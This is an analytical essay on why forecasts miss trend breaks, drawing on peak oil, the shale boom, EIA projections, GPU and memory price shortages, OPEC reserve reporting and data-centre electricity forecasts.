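While *Q* is small, output grows by a nearly constant percentage. Growth slows as *Q* rises, and output peaks when half of the oil is gone. With 1955 output of 2.42 billion barrels, the equation puts the peak at about 1965 if *U* is 150 billion, about 1972 if it is 200 billion, and about 1984 if it is 300 billion, which the US Department of the Interior considered reasonable at the time. Doubling *U* delays the peak by only 19 years, which makes the forecast look more robust than it is.

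Hubbert's total covered only oil that companies could produce with the methods of the day. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak, but not to delay the peak by much.

Output did peak in 1970, and Hubbert became famous. The peak seemed to settle in his favour a dispute with the US Geological Survey under Vincent McKelvey, which had estimated the total at up to 590 billion barrels, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* (2014). Hubbert's date was close, but his curves were too low. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* notes that companies produced 3.5 billion barrels in 1970, against 3 billion on his higher curve. Output in 2000 was 2.3 times what Hubbert's curve indicated, the energy researcher Vaclav Smil writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* (2020).

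The method did worse for gas. In 1956 Hubbert expected gas output to peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year, and he later changed this to 18 trillion in 1975. Output was still above 18 trillion in every year from 1993 to 2007, before shale made much difference. Deming puts cumulative US oil output at 239 billion barrels by 2021. Subtracting output after 2008 leaves about 198 billion, so by the end of 2008 companies had produced almost all of Hubbert's higher total and were still producing 5 million barrels a day. A forecaster could have concluded from these figures alone that the assumed total was too low.

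Hubbert's own paper described a case in which new technology had revived production. Oil output in Illinois peaked soon after discoveries began there in about 1905, then declined for 25 years. Companies started exploring with seismographs in 1937, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak, which Deming puts at about four times the first. Hubbert knew that a production curve could have several peaks, but he drew the national forecast with one. His forecast was conditional on existing technology and got the timing of the first peak roughly right, so Deming's conclusion that the method never had any predictive validity seems too harsh. However, the forecast could not show whether a new technique would start a second rise.

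### A new way to extract the oil

A conventional well taps oil or gas that has collected in porous rock and flows fairly easily. In shale and other tight rock, the pores connect so poorly that a vertical well drains very little. Companies learned to turn the drill sideways and follow the layer for a long distance, then pump in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so oil and gas can escape.

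This turned rock that geologists had left out of their estimates into reserves, the part of a resource that companies can extract at a profit. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, dates the sharp rise in shale gas productivity to about 2008. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the rise to longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates. Tight oil production then grew rapidly in the early 2010s.

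### What the official projections showed

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) collects the main long-range projection from each edition of the Annual Energy Outlook. The table compares each year's actual output with the EIA's projection for 2015 in that year's edition. Oil is in millions of barrels a day and gas in trillions of cubic feet a year.

| Year | Oil output | Oil projected for 2015 | Gas output | Gas projected for 2015 |
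|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 18.1 | 20.8 |
| 2006 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| 2007 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| 2009 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 20.6 | 19.1 |
| 2010 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| 2011 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| 2012 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 24.0 | 23.7 |
| 2013 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| 2014 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 25.7 | 24.6 |
| 2015 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 27.1 | 26.4 |

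The output figures include later revisions, but these make little difference here. The EIA's estimates of output in the year before each edition were within 4% of the revised figures for oil and within 2% for gas.

Gas broke its trend first. Output had stayed between 18.1 and 19.6 trillion cubic feet from 1993 to 2007, then reached 20.2 trillion in 2008. The EIA's forecasters saw the rise but treated it as temporary. Their 2010 edition projected a fall from 20.6 trillion in 2009 to 18.9 trillion by 2013. The 2011 edition raised the projection for 2015 substantially, but it was still 17% too low.

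The consistent direction of forecasters' short-range errors was a better clue than the size of any one error. In every edition of its forecast from 2006 to 2015, the EIA underestimated gas output for that edition's year. Some misses were tiny and none was larger than about 8%, but by 2011 there had been six in a row. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely and independent, six consecutive misses in the same direction happen by chance about one time in 32.

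In oil, the decline ended before the boom began. From 1993 to 2008, output fell by an average of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. In 2009 it rose by about 7%, which was about five standard deviations above the average change, so even a test that assumes a random walk with drift would have flagged this. The EIA had projected the 2009 figure almost exactly, but it expected output to stay between 5.4 and 5.6 million barrels a day until 2015. Growth of 2% in 2010 and 3% in 2011 didn't clearly contradict that forecast, but growth of 15% in 2012 did.

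The EIA then raised its oil projections quickly, but in each edition it expected growth to level off within a few years. The projected plateau was about 7.5 million barrels a day in the 2013 edition, about 9.6 million in the 2014 edition and about 10.6 million in the 2015 edition. The forecasters kept allowing for a one-time rise in the level of output, but output behaved more as if its trend had become steeper. By 2019 it had reached 12.3 million barrels a day, according to the EIA's *United States produces more crude oil than any country, ever* (2024).

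The EIA describes its figures as projections under stated assumptions, including unchanged laws, and publishes alternative cases to show a range. In its March 2026 retrospective, it found that from the late 2000s gas output grew faster than in nearly all of these cases, and in some years exceeded even the case that assumed larger resources and faster technical progress. Oil output generally fell between the low-supply and high-supply cases, but even the high-supply cases underestimated how fast it would grow. The range allowed for more oil and better technology, but not for how fast companies would use them.

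### Hamilton's argument in 2013

By early 2013, US oil output was clearly rising, and the argument was about how much this changed. In Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (April 2013), the economist James Hamilton responded to claims that "peak oil is dead" by revisiting two predictions from 2005. The oil investor Boone Pickens had said that the world could not produce more than 84 million barrels a day, while the consultant Daniel Yergin had said that capacity could reach 101 million by 2010. Hamilton thought Pickens had been closer to the truth. World output of liquid fuels was 89.3 million barrels a day by December 2012, but more than half of the growth since May 2005 had come from biofuels and liquids extracted from natural gas. Output of crude oil itself had grown by only 1.7 million barrels a day, and its price was almost twice the $60 a barrel that Pickens had predicted for the end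 of 2005.

Shale had not changed Hamilton's mind. Texas produced almost 2 million barrels a day in 2012, which was 800,000 more than in 2010 but still 1.4 million below its 1970 peak. He had not heard anyone suggest that the state would get close to that peak again. He also pointed out that output from individual tight oil wells fell very quickly.

In the comments, a reader named Jeffrey Brown compared the shale boom to the earlier rise in Alaskan oil. New oil from Alaska had helped raise US output from 8.1 million barrels a day in 1976 to 9.0 million in 1985, but by 2008 output had fallen to 5.0 million. Brown expected shale to produce another temporary rise, with a peak below that of 1985.

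Most of these premises were sound. World crude output had grown slowly despite high prices, and Alaska's production had risen and later fallen. Hamilton was also right about how quickly the wells decline. *2016 Tight Oil Reality Check* (Hughes, 2016) estimated that a tight oil well's output typically falls by 75–85% over its first three years. Without new drilling, output from a whole field would fall by 30–45% a year.

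Forecasters mistakenly treated the steep decline of individual wells as a limit on total output. Suppose a new well produces 100 barrels a day in its first year, 50 in its second, 30 in its third, 20 in its fourth and nothing afterwards. If companies drill 1,000 such wells every year, total output climbs to 200,000 barrels a day and stays there. If they learn to make each new well twice as productive, total output climbs to 400,000 within four years, even though every well declines as fast as before. Steep decline forces companies to keep drilling to maintain output, but it also makes total output respond quickly when drilling increases or wells improve. Good drilling sites eventually run out, but the decline of individual wells doesn't show when.

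The comparison with 1970 had a similar weakness, because it used the level of output, while the evidence of a break was in how fast output was growing. Texas had added about 400,000 barrels a day each year since 2010. At that pace, it would close the remaining gap of 1.4 million barrels a day in three and a half years. Hamilton had good reason to doubt that the pace would last, but a return to the peak was not far-fetched.

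US output passed Brown's ceiling in 2015, when it averaged 9.4 million barrels a day. Texas alone averaged a record 5.8 million in 2025, according to the Texas Oil & Gas Association's *Monthly Energy Economics Review* (2026). That is about 70% above the 1970 peak. Alaska was a poor precedent, probably because its rise in output depended on a few large fields, whereas shale drillers had a technique they could keep improving and use elsewhere.

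### The Monterey Shale and Hughes's warnings

Forecasters also overestimated shale oil. The EIA estimated that California's Monterey Shale contained about two-thirds of the tight oil recoverable in the United States with existing technology. David Hughes, an earth scientist who had spent 32 years at the Geological Survey of Canada, criticised the estimate in a 2013 report, and the EIA later cut it by 96%. The Monterey was still producing relatively little tight oil in 2016.

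Hughes thought that official forecasts for the rest of the industry were also too high. In 2014 he calculated that the EIA's forecast of recovery through 2040 in the Bakken and the Eagle Ford, two of the main tight oil areas, was 42% above his own most likely case. His evidence looked stronger in December 2016. National tight oil output had fallen by 13% between March 2015 and June 2016, and by an estimated 19% by November. Five of the seven major areas he followed were below their peaks, and only the Spraberry and the Wolfcamp, both in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, were still growing. The EIA nevertheless projected total US output of 11.3 million barrels a day in 2040, which Hughes called "a very bullish forecast". A summary of his study, Post Carbon Institute's *2016 Tight Oil Reality Check* (2016), called the EIA's projection of strong growth from 2017 "highly improbable".

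Within two years the warning looked badly wrong. US output grew by 17% in 2018 to 10.96 million barrels a day, breaking the 1970 record (EIA, *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018*, 2019). In 2019 it passed the level projected for 2040. The EIA's 2016 projection, which Hughes had considered too high, was 25% too low for 2019.

Hughes had argued that companies were drilling their best sites first and that better technology would exhaust an area sooner without greatly increasing the total recovered. Some of this may still prove right, since his estimates ran to 2040. He was right that very productive areas are rare. The Permian Basin produced 6.6 million of the country's 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). But when output fell after a drop in oil prices and drilling, he took the fall as evidence that most areas were past their peak. He also underestimated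 how much one area could add.

### Which early signs were useful?

The Monterey differed most clearly from the successful areas in actual production. When Hamilton wrote in 2013, Texas companies had added 800,000 barrels a day in two years. The case for the Monterey rested on an estimate of recoverable oil that growing output had not confirmed. Such an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 25, as this one was, without any fall in production.

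Output per new well was another useful sign. Hughes found that wells' production in their first six months improved significantly between 2011 and 2016 in all the major areas except the Eagle Ford and the Niobrara. The three Permian areas improved the most and had caught up with the best part of the Bakken. Better technology was only part of the reason, because companies had also concentrated on their best sites when prices fell. Even so, these figures gave more reason to expect growth in the Permian than the fall in national output did.

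Natural gas output rose above its old range in 2008, four years before oil output surged, and the same drilling methods drove both increases. A forecaster who knew this had reason to take the first rise in oil seriously. But success in one kind of rock did not guarantee success in another, and the same analogy could make the Monterey shale look promising.

In June 2016 most of the major tight oil areas were in decline, so a forecaster who judged the boom by how many areas were growing would have wrongly concluded that it was over. The Permian was large enough for its growth to raise national output to a new record while other areas recovered or lagged.

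## How do prices distort the picture of technological progress?

Oil output can rise because companies find a better way to extract oil, or because higher oil prices make more wells profitable. Often both happen at once, and a chart of output or a test for a trend break shows only the combined effect. Economists call this an identification problem, because the data fit more than one explanation and more of the same data doesn't help to choose between them.

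To separate the two causes, a forecaster needs to know the price elasticity of supply, the percentage change in output that follows a one per cent change in price. Write *ε* for this elasticity, *g*<sub>Q</sub> for the growth of output, *g*<sub>P</sub> for the growth of the price and *g*<sub>A</sub> for the growth that better technology would have produced at a constant price. For small changes,

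$$g_Q = g_A + \varepsilon\, g_P$$

Suppose output grows by 10% in a year when the price rises by 5%. If the elasticity is 1.2, the price accounts for 6 points of the growth and technology for 4. With the same output figures but an elasticity of 0.2, the price accounts for only 1 point and technology for 9.

### Past prices in curves and reserves

A curve fitted to past output reflects past prices. Hubbert's logistic equation treats the total that will ever be extracted as a constant, but companies drilled only the wells they expected to be profitable at the prices of the time. The total that best fits their output is therefore roughly what they would eventually extract if prices and techniques stayed the same.

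Straight trend lines have the same weakness. If the price has risen by 3% a year and the elasticity is 1.2, about 3.6 percentage points of annual growth came from the rising price. When the price levels off, growth slows by that amount. A statistical test may then correctly report a slope change, even though technology is improving as fast as before.

Reserves, which include only profitable oil, also rise with the price. A field might hold 100 million barrels that cost less than $50 each to extract and another 60 million that cost between $50 and $80. At a price of $50, its reserves are 100 million barrels. If the price rises to $80, they become 160 million, although nobody has discovered any oil. A new technique that cuts every cost by three-eighths has the same effect at the old price, because barrels that used to cost $80 to extract now cost $50. Someone who sees only the reserves cannot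 tell whether the price rose or the technology improved.

### How strongly do oil companies respond to prices?

Newell and Prest (2019), in *The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom*, used data on more than 150,000 wells in Texas, North Dakota, California, Oklahoma and Colorado to estimate how oil producers respond to prices. They looked separately at how many wells companies drill, how quickly they bring new wells into production and how much they pump from existing wells.

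Nearly all of the response came from drilling. A 1% rise in price led to about 1.3% more drilling of conventional wells and 1.6% more drilling of unconventional ones, the horizontal wells of the shale boom. Once a company had drilled a well, the price made little difference to how fast the oil flowed. The fall in oil prices in 2014 and 2015 offers a rough check, since according to the working paper, Newell and Prest (2017), the price dropped by 46% in a year and drilling by about 60%. That suggests about 1.3% less drilling for each 1% fall in price.

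Technology also affects the price, which complicates this kind of estimate. If a new technique makes drilling cheaper, companies drill more and the extra oil pushes the price down. More drilling then coincides with lower prices, which makes companies look less responsive to price than they are. Newell and Prest therefore used the part of the oil price's movement that matched movements in the prices of other industrial raw materials, reasoning that world demand drives most of it. In the working paper, this raised the estimates from 0.9 to 1.2 for conventional wells and from 1.2 to 1.6 for unconventional ones. For unconventional wells, though, a statistical test did not show that the correction was necessary.

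Higher prices also lowered the output of the average new well. Newell and Prest report elasticities of −0.2 for conventional wells and −0.4 for unconventional ones, so total supply responded a little less than drilling did, with elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.2 respectively. This is probably because high prices make poorer sites worth drilling, while companies return to their best sites when prices are low.

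Output per new well can therefore be a misleading sign of technological progress. With an elasticity of −0.4, a 46% fall in the price would raise it by about 28% without any improvement in technique. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2017 version found only a small and statistically insignificant effect of prices on initial output, and it attributed the steady rise in shale wells' output since 2005 to technology.

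Although the two supply elasticities are similar, the shale boom greatly increased the number of barrels that a price change brings to market. An unconventional well initially produced about ten times as much oil as a conventional one, and about five times as much over the long run, and companies were drilling many more of them. Shale made the supply response 13 times larger in the published simulations and about 9 times larger in the working paper. In the working paper, a price rise of $10 a barrel added 110,000 barrels a day after five years under 2005 conditions and 960,000 under 2015 conditions.

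In the same published simulations, a lasting rise in the oil price from $50 to $80 adds 0.6 million barrels a day after six months, 1.4 million after one year, 2.4 million after two and 4.2 million after five. The last figure is almost as large as the increase in US output between 2008 and 2015. A forecaster who ignored the price would see output climb further and further above the old trend for five years, as if the trend's slope had changed. But the price rose only once, and its full effect takes years because companies need time to drill.

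Both high prices and technology caused the boom. Bjornland, Nordvik and Rohrer (2019) point out that the industry's supply elasticity depends on the technology of the marginal producer, the one whose output is just worth selling at the current price. If the response before shale was a thirteenth as large, the same rise to $80 would have added only about 0.3 million barrels a day in five years. High prices helped to pay for early shale drilling, and shale technology made production respond far more to high prices. Because the effects of price and technology multiplied, there is no single correct way to divide the boom between them.

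Price reversals can still provide evidence of technological progress. If high prices alone had raised US oil output, output should have stayed down after prices fell. It did dip in 2015 and 2016, but it set a record in 2018, when oil was still much cheaper than in mid-2014. That is hard to explain without a lasting improvement in technology.

### Better techniques or better sites?

The average new shale well also improved because companies changed where they drilled. In a hypothetical oil field, new wells produce 600 barrels a day in the core and 300 on the fringe. Companies at first drill equal numbers of each, so the average is 450. Later they drill 80% of their wells in the core, and a better technique raises every well's output by 20%. The average is now 648, a gain of 44%. The better technique and the change of location each multiplied the average by 1.2. The gain from technique may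 continue, but the gain from location ends when companies are drilling only in the core, and reverses when the core is full.

In *Spatial variability of tight oil well productivity and the impact of technology*, Montgomery and O'Sullivan (2017) measured this split in the Bakken and the neighbouring Three Forks formation in North Dakota. They had data on nearly 4,000 wells from a 42-month period, according to *Predicting productivity*, Travers's account of the study for MIT. They compared three models like those the industry was using with two that earth scientists use for problems such as estimating snow depth on a mountain.

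One of the two was regression-kriging. In a simple form, it describes the output *y* of well *i* as

$$y_i = \beta x_i + u(s_i) + e_i$$

Here *x* is the design of the well, such as its length and the amount of sand, and *β* is the effect of that design. The term *u*(*s*) is the effect of the location *s*, and *e* is noise. The regression first estimates how much output the design explains. Kriging then models how the unexplained output varies by location. If neighbouring wells all produce more than expected from their designs, the rock there is probably good. The method estimates the quality of the rock at any spot from the surrounding wells, giving more weight to nearer ones, and uses this to correct the estimated effect of design.

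Simpler models account for location only coarsely, for example with one average for each large area or a smooth surface across the whole field, but rock quality can change over much shorter distances. When companies adopt new designs and move to better rock at the same time, these models overestimate the benefit of the designs by including some of the benefit of the rock.

Montgomery and O'Sullivan found that only about half of the improvement in well output came from technology, and the rest came from drilling in better places. Simpler models substantially overstated technology's share, and the EIA was using one for its projections. If they are right, official forecasters were extending a trend that would partly end when the best sites ran out.

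Low oil prices, which push companies back to their best sites, probably explain only part of the shift in this study. Its data end in early 2015, less than a year after prices began to fall, so companies must have made much of the shift while prices were high. They may have done so because they had learned where the good rock was.

Marianne Kah of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, a former chief economist of the oil company ConocoPhillips, replied in *Uncertainties in Forecasting US Tight Oil Production* (Kah, 2018). Kah accepted the method but thought readers had drawn too much from it. The criticism applied to the EIA's 2014 approach, which used county-level estimates of oil recovery per well. By 2017 the agency was dividing its estimates by area within each rock formation as well as by county, which could reduce the error. Kah also thought that half was a large contribution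 for technology to make, given how many things affect a well's output.

Kah also objected that initial output leaves out some real progress. Drilling the same well in fewer days, for example, lowers costs without changing the well's output. Kah suggested separating lasting cost reductions from those that come and go with oil prices and drilling activity. Kah noted that Bakken companies changed their fracturing method in 2015, just after the study's data end, which probably broke the relationship the study had measured. In *Unravelling the US Shale Productivity Gains*, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies similarly concluded that the move to better sites was important in the years after the price fall but did not explain all of the gains.

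The finding that half of the gain came from location therefore seems sound for that field and period, but it was not evidence that the boom was about to end. Forecasters could use it to identify which half of the past trend might continue.

### The same problem in AI hardware

The computing power that AI companies buy equals their spending multiplied by the number of operations per second that each dollar buys. If spending triples in a year and better chips raise operations per dollar 1.4-fold, the amount bought grows 4.2-fold. If the chips improve just as much but scarcity raises their price by 30%, measured operations per dollar grow only 1.08-fold (1.4 ÷ 1.3), and the amount bought grows 3.2-fold.

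What happens next depends on whether the scarcity lasts:

| | Spending | Operations per dollar | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | ×3 | ×1.4 | ×4.2 |
| Year 1, prices rise by 30% | ×3 | ×1.08 | ×3.2 |
| Year 2 if prices stay high | ×3 | ×1.4 | ×4.2 |
| Year 2 if prices return to normal | ×3 | ×1.82 | ×5.5 |

If prices stay high, the series shows a level shift. If they return to normal, compute grows 17.6-fold over the two years, as it would have without the shortage, but a forecaster who looks only at yearly growth might announce a slowdown in the first year and an acceleration in the second.

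Spending can be misleading in the opposite direction if buyers need a fixed number of chips and will pay whatever they cost. In the example, spending would then grow 3.9-fold instead of threefold, so investment would seem to accelerate, but compute would still grow 4.2-fold.

### Rental prices during the shortage of 2026

The cleanest way to measure scarcity is to follow the price of a product that doesn't change. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs as many operations today as when it was new, so any change in its rental price must come from the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange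 such rentals, attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI and to shortages of memory and other parts.

That is an increase of 38% in five months, so a dollar spent on a new contract bought 28% less computing from the same chip. If hardware normally improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent years, the price rise cancelled nearly ten months of progress for a customer signing a new contract.

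Published price lists would have been a poor guide to this. SemiAnalysis explains that customers rent most capacity through private contracts of six months or longer. Providers also advertise "on-demand" prices for customers who want a chip immediately, but they often leave these unchanged for long periods. When demand rises, the chips sell out first and the advertised price goes up later. By early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for all types of chip, so new customers could not rent any at the listed prices.

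Advertised prices can be much higher than the prices customers actually pay. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the $2.74 shown by an index of actual transactions. A forecaster who used advertised prices for one year and transaction prices for the next could mistake that gap for a change in the cost of computing.

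Changes in the mix of chips also distort price trends. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell. But each median covers whatever providers listed that month. The newest group includes the RTX 5090, which did not go on sale until January 2025, so its first and last medians cannot cover the same selection of chips. An index for a single model avoids most of this problem. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate indexes for three Nvidia chips, which combine listed prices with surveys of contracts and use weights designed to prevent jumps when the mix of sources changes.

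### Memory prices and capital spending

Memory prices rose even faster than the price of computing time. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, were on track to reach four to five times their level of a year earlier. Prices rose by about another 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the market research firm TrendForce. In November, TrendForce expected a rise of 10–15% in the fourth quarter and smaller rises through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

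Price growth can slow while the shortage continues. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. When sellers ration a product, buyers may be unable to get it at the quoted price, so the price understates how scarce it is.

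These increases raise the capital spending figures that forecasters often use as an indicator of AI growth. In April 2026, Microsoft told investors that it expected to invest about $190 billion during the year, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta raised its plan for the year by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and gave component prices as one of two reasons. Meta did not say how much of the increase was due to prices.

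The price effect may be much larger across the industry. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected in August that capital spending by the major cloud companies would grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Together, these projections imply that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9% in 2027 despite the rapid growth in total spending.

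This result depends on a projection for 2027 that may be unreliable. If memory really took almost half of Microsoft's budget after such steep price rises, the company's figure of $25 billion for all components looks low. But the two estimates date from different months, and Microsoft did not say which earlier prices it was comparing with. At the least, forecasters should not convert growth in capital spending directly into growth in computing power.

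Accounting can also change the total. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft's plans were largely unchanged, but by July it had lowered its stated capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion because an accounting change would move some future data centre leases out of that category.

### What price-performance charts leave out

Operations per dollar depend on chip prices as well as technology. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. With only twelve quarters of data, a forecaster could have mistaken the first period for stagnation and the second for an acceleration, when both mainly reflected the timing of a new chip generation.

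Part of the measured progress comes from lower inflation-adjusted prices rather than better chips. In Epoch's table, the H100's performance per dollar rises by 25% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, because Epoch's estimate of its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and general inflation made each dollar worth less.

Most of the other chips have a single price for the whole period. Epoch's series therefore cannot show when a shortage makes an existing chip more expensive, and it ends in the last quarter of 2025, before most of the rise in rents. Epoch AI (2026) still listed the 49% figure among its current trends in November 2026. The figure may be a good estimate of how fast hardware was improving, but it does not measure what a dollar would buy in 2026.

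Epoch uses the selling price for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but for the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses the cost of having them made. On this basis, one of Google's chips offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. Some of that advantage comes from comparing Google's cost with Nvidia's price, so a shift of spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would raise average performance per dollar even if neither company improved its technology.

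A change of method can look like a trend break. Rahman's 2024 estimate for Epoch AI, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, was much lower than the newer estimate of 49%. The older estimate used the release prices of leading chips and included a share of the server cost. The newer one leaves out the server and gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent most. The difference between 30% and 49% is therefore not evidence that hardware progress has accelerated. Our World in Data's widely used chart, *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), uses another method. It counts only the purchase price, without electricity or cooling, and measures performance at a higher numerical precision than modern AI training typically uses.

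The price of using AI models can exaggerate progress for the opposite reason, because competition reduces profit margins. A developer that halves the price of its own model may have made it twice as efficient, or may only have accepted a smaller profit. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a decline that combines better hardware, more efficient algorithms and economic forces. To control for competition, the study looked separately at open models, whose weights anyone can download. Several companies can offer the same open model, which should keep its price closer to the cost of running it.

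## How do incentives and institutional rules bias the figures?

Prices can distort figures even when everyone reports them accurately. Errors also come from people who gain by reporting a high or low number, forecasters with a stake in the answer, and rules about what forecasters must assume.

Bias does not always distort a trend. Suppose the reported figure equals the true figure multiplied by a bias factor. Write *g*<sub>R</sub> for the growth of the reported figure, *g*<sub>T</sub> for true growth and *g*<sub>B</sub> for the growth of the bias factor. For small changes,

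$$g_R = g_T + g_B$$

A country that overstates its oil reserves by 20% every year still reports the right growth rate. If it starts overstating them this year, the series shows a level shift that never happened, and if it exaggerates more each year, growth looks faster than it is. A forecaster judging a suspected break therefore needs to know whether the incentives or rules changed at about the same time.

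### Oil reserves and OPEC quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began limiting its members' output in 1982. Several members then reported much larger reserves. Kuwait raised its figure from 64 billion barrels to 90 billion in 1985. In 1988 Iran's figure rose from 49 billion to 93 billion, Iraq's from 47 billion to 100 billion, Abu Dhabi's from 31 billion to 92 billion and Venezuela's from 25 billion to 56 billion. Saudi Arabia's rose from 170 billion to about 258 billion in 1990. Together, the revisions added about 300 billion barrels, more than American companies have produced since the industry began.

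Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, who had spent their careers in the oil industry, wrote in *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998) that these countries had raised their reserve figures only to obtain larger export quotas. The timing fits, and OPEC members did discuss using reserves as one basis for dividing production. But OPEC never published a formula linking quotas to reserves, and the governments kept data on individual fields secret, so outsiders could not verify why the figures rose or whether the oil existed.

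Part of the increase also has an innocent explanation. Foreign companies had made many of the earlier estimates, often cautiously, before governments took over the fields in the 1970s. Venezuela also began counting very heavy oil that it had previously left out. But the trade newsletter Petroleum Intelligence Weekly reported in 2006 that, according to internal Kuwaiti documents, the country had about 48 billion barrels of oil left, roughly half the official figure. The revisions probably combined overdue corrections with exaggeration, in proportions that differed by country.

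These increases look like a burst of discovery on a chart of world reserves. Saudi Arabia then kept reporting about 260 billion barrels for more than 25 years while extracting roughly 3 billion a year. New oil may have replaced what it pumped, but it is unlikely to have done so almost exactly every year. Such a steady series would hide a real rise or fall in reserves, so a forecaster could miss a real change instead of seeing a false one.

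### Forecasts that assume the law will not change

The EIA's main projection assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary policies expire on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar developers, so each projection left out support that developers went on to receive. In its 2026 retrospective, the EIA says this made it underestimate renewable energy. The same assumption made it overestimate energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, because new laws generally reduced energy intensity.

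Assuming that current law will stay unchanged keeps a government agency from having to predict what Congress will do, and shows lawmakers what is likely to happen if they do nothing. But the resulting projection is misleading when readers treat it as a forecast. The projected line flattens when a tax credit is due to expire. If Congress renews the credit, the real series carries on, and the growing gap looks like a break in the technology's trend when it only reflects the renewal.

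Besides the tax credit renewals, the EIA attributes its misses to rapid falls in the cost of wind and solar equipment, more output from each unit of capacity, and state rules requiring renewable power. An analyst who blamed every miss on tax credits would have overlooked a lasting fall in costs. The bias can also reverse. A 2022 law extended the credits into the 2030s, but Congress cut them short for wind and solar in 2025. A projection made in 2023 under the same rule therefore assumed too much support from tax credits.

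The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich countries, underestimated solar power even though its central scenario used a looser rule, which since 2010 has generally allowed for policies that governments had announced as well as those already in force. According to a 2015 study of the IEA's record by Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell, the scenario's 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. The world reached that level in January 2015.

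Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the pattern famous with a chart showing successive editions projecting that yearly solar installations would stay close to their latest level. Actual installations kept rising, from about 50 GW in 2015 to more than 300 GW in 2023. The IEA replies that its scenarios explore the consequences of policies and are not forecasts. That fairly describes their purpose, but it doesn't explain why the errors kept going in the same direction, as the EIA's had for natural gas. Since the IEA allowed for announced policies and still projected too little, it probably also underestimated how quickly costs would fall and factories would expand.

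### Data centres and the demand for electricity

Forecasters have expected computing to transform electricity demand before. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and chips together used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within a decade. Mills had produced the underlying estimate for the Greening Earth Society, a group set up by a cooperative that supplied coal to power companies. The sponsor stood to gain from a high forecast, though that alone did not make the estimate wrong.

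Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the mistakes by checking the assumptions one at a time. For example, Huber and Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, when a desktop and monitor typically drew 100 to 200. Koomey concluded that Mills had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. The laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity in 1999, or 3% including telecommunications equipment and electronics manufacturing.

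Electricity demand from data centres did grow fast for a few years, doubling between 2000 and 2005 by Koomey's later estimate. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that it could nearly double again by 2011. But Koomey found that US data centres used only about 36% more electricity in 2010 than in 2005. The recession slowed purchases of new servers, and companies learned to run many programs on one machine and to waste less power on cooling. The Berkeley laboratory later put consumption at about 60 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year from 2014 to 2016. Total US electricity use hardly grew in the 2010s either.

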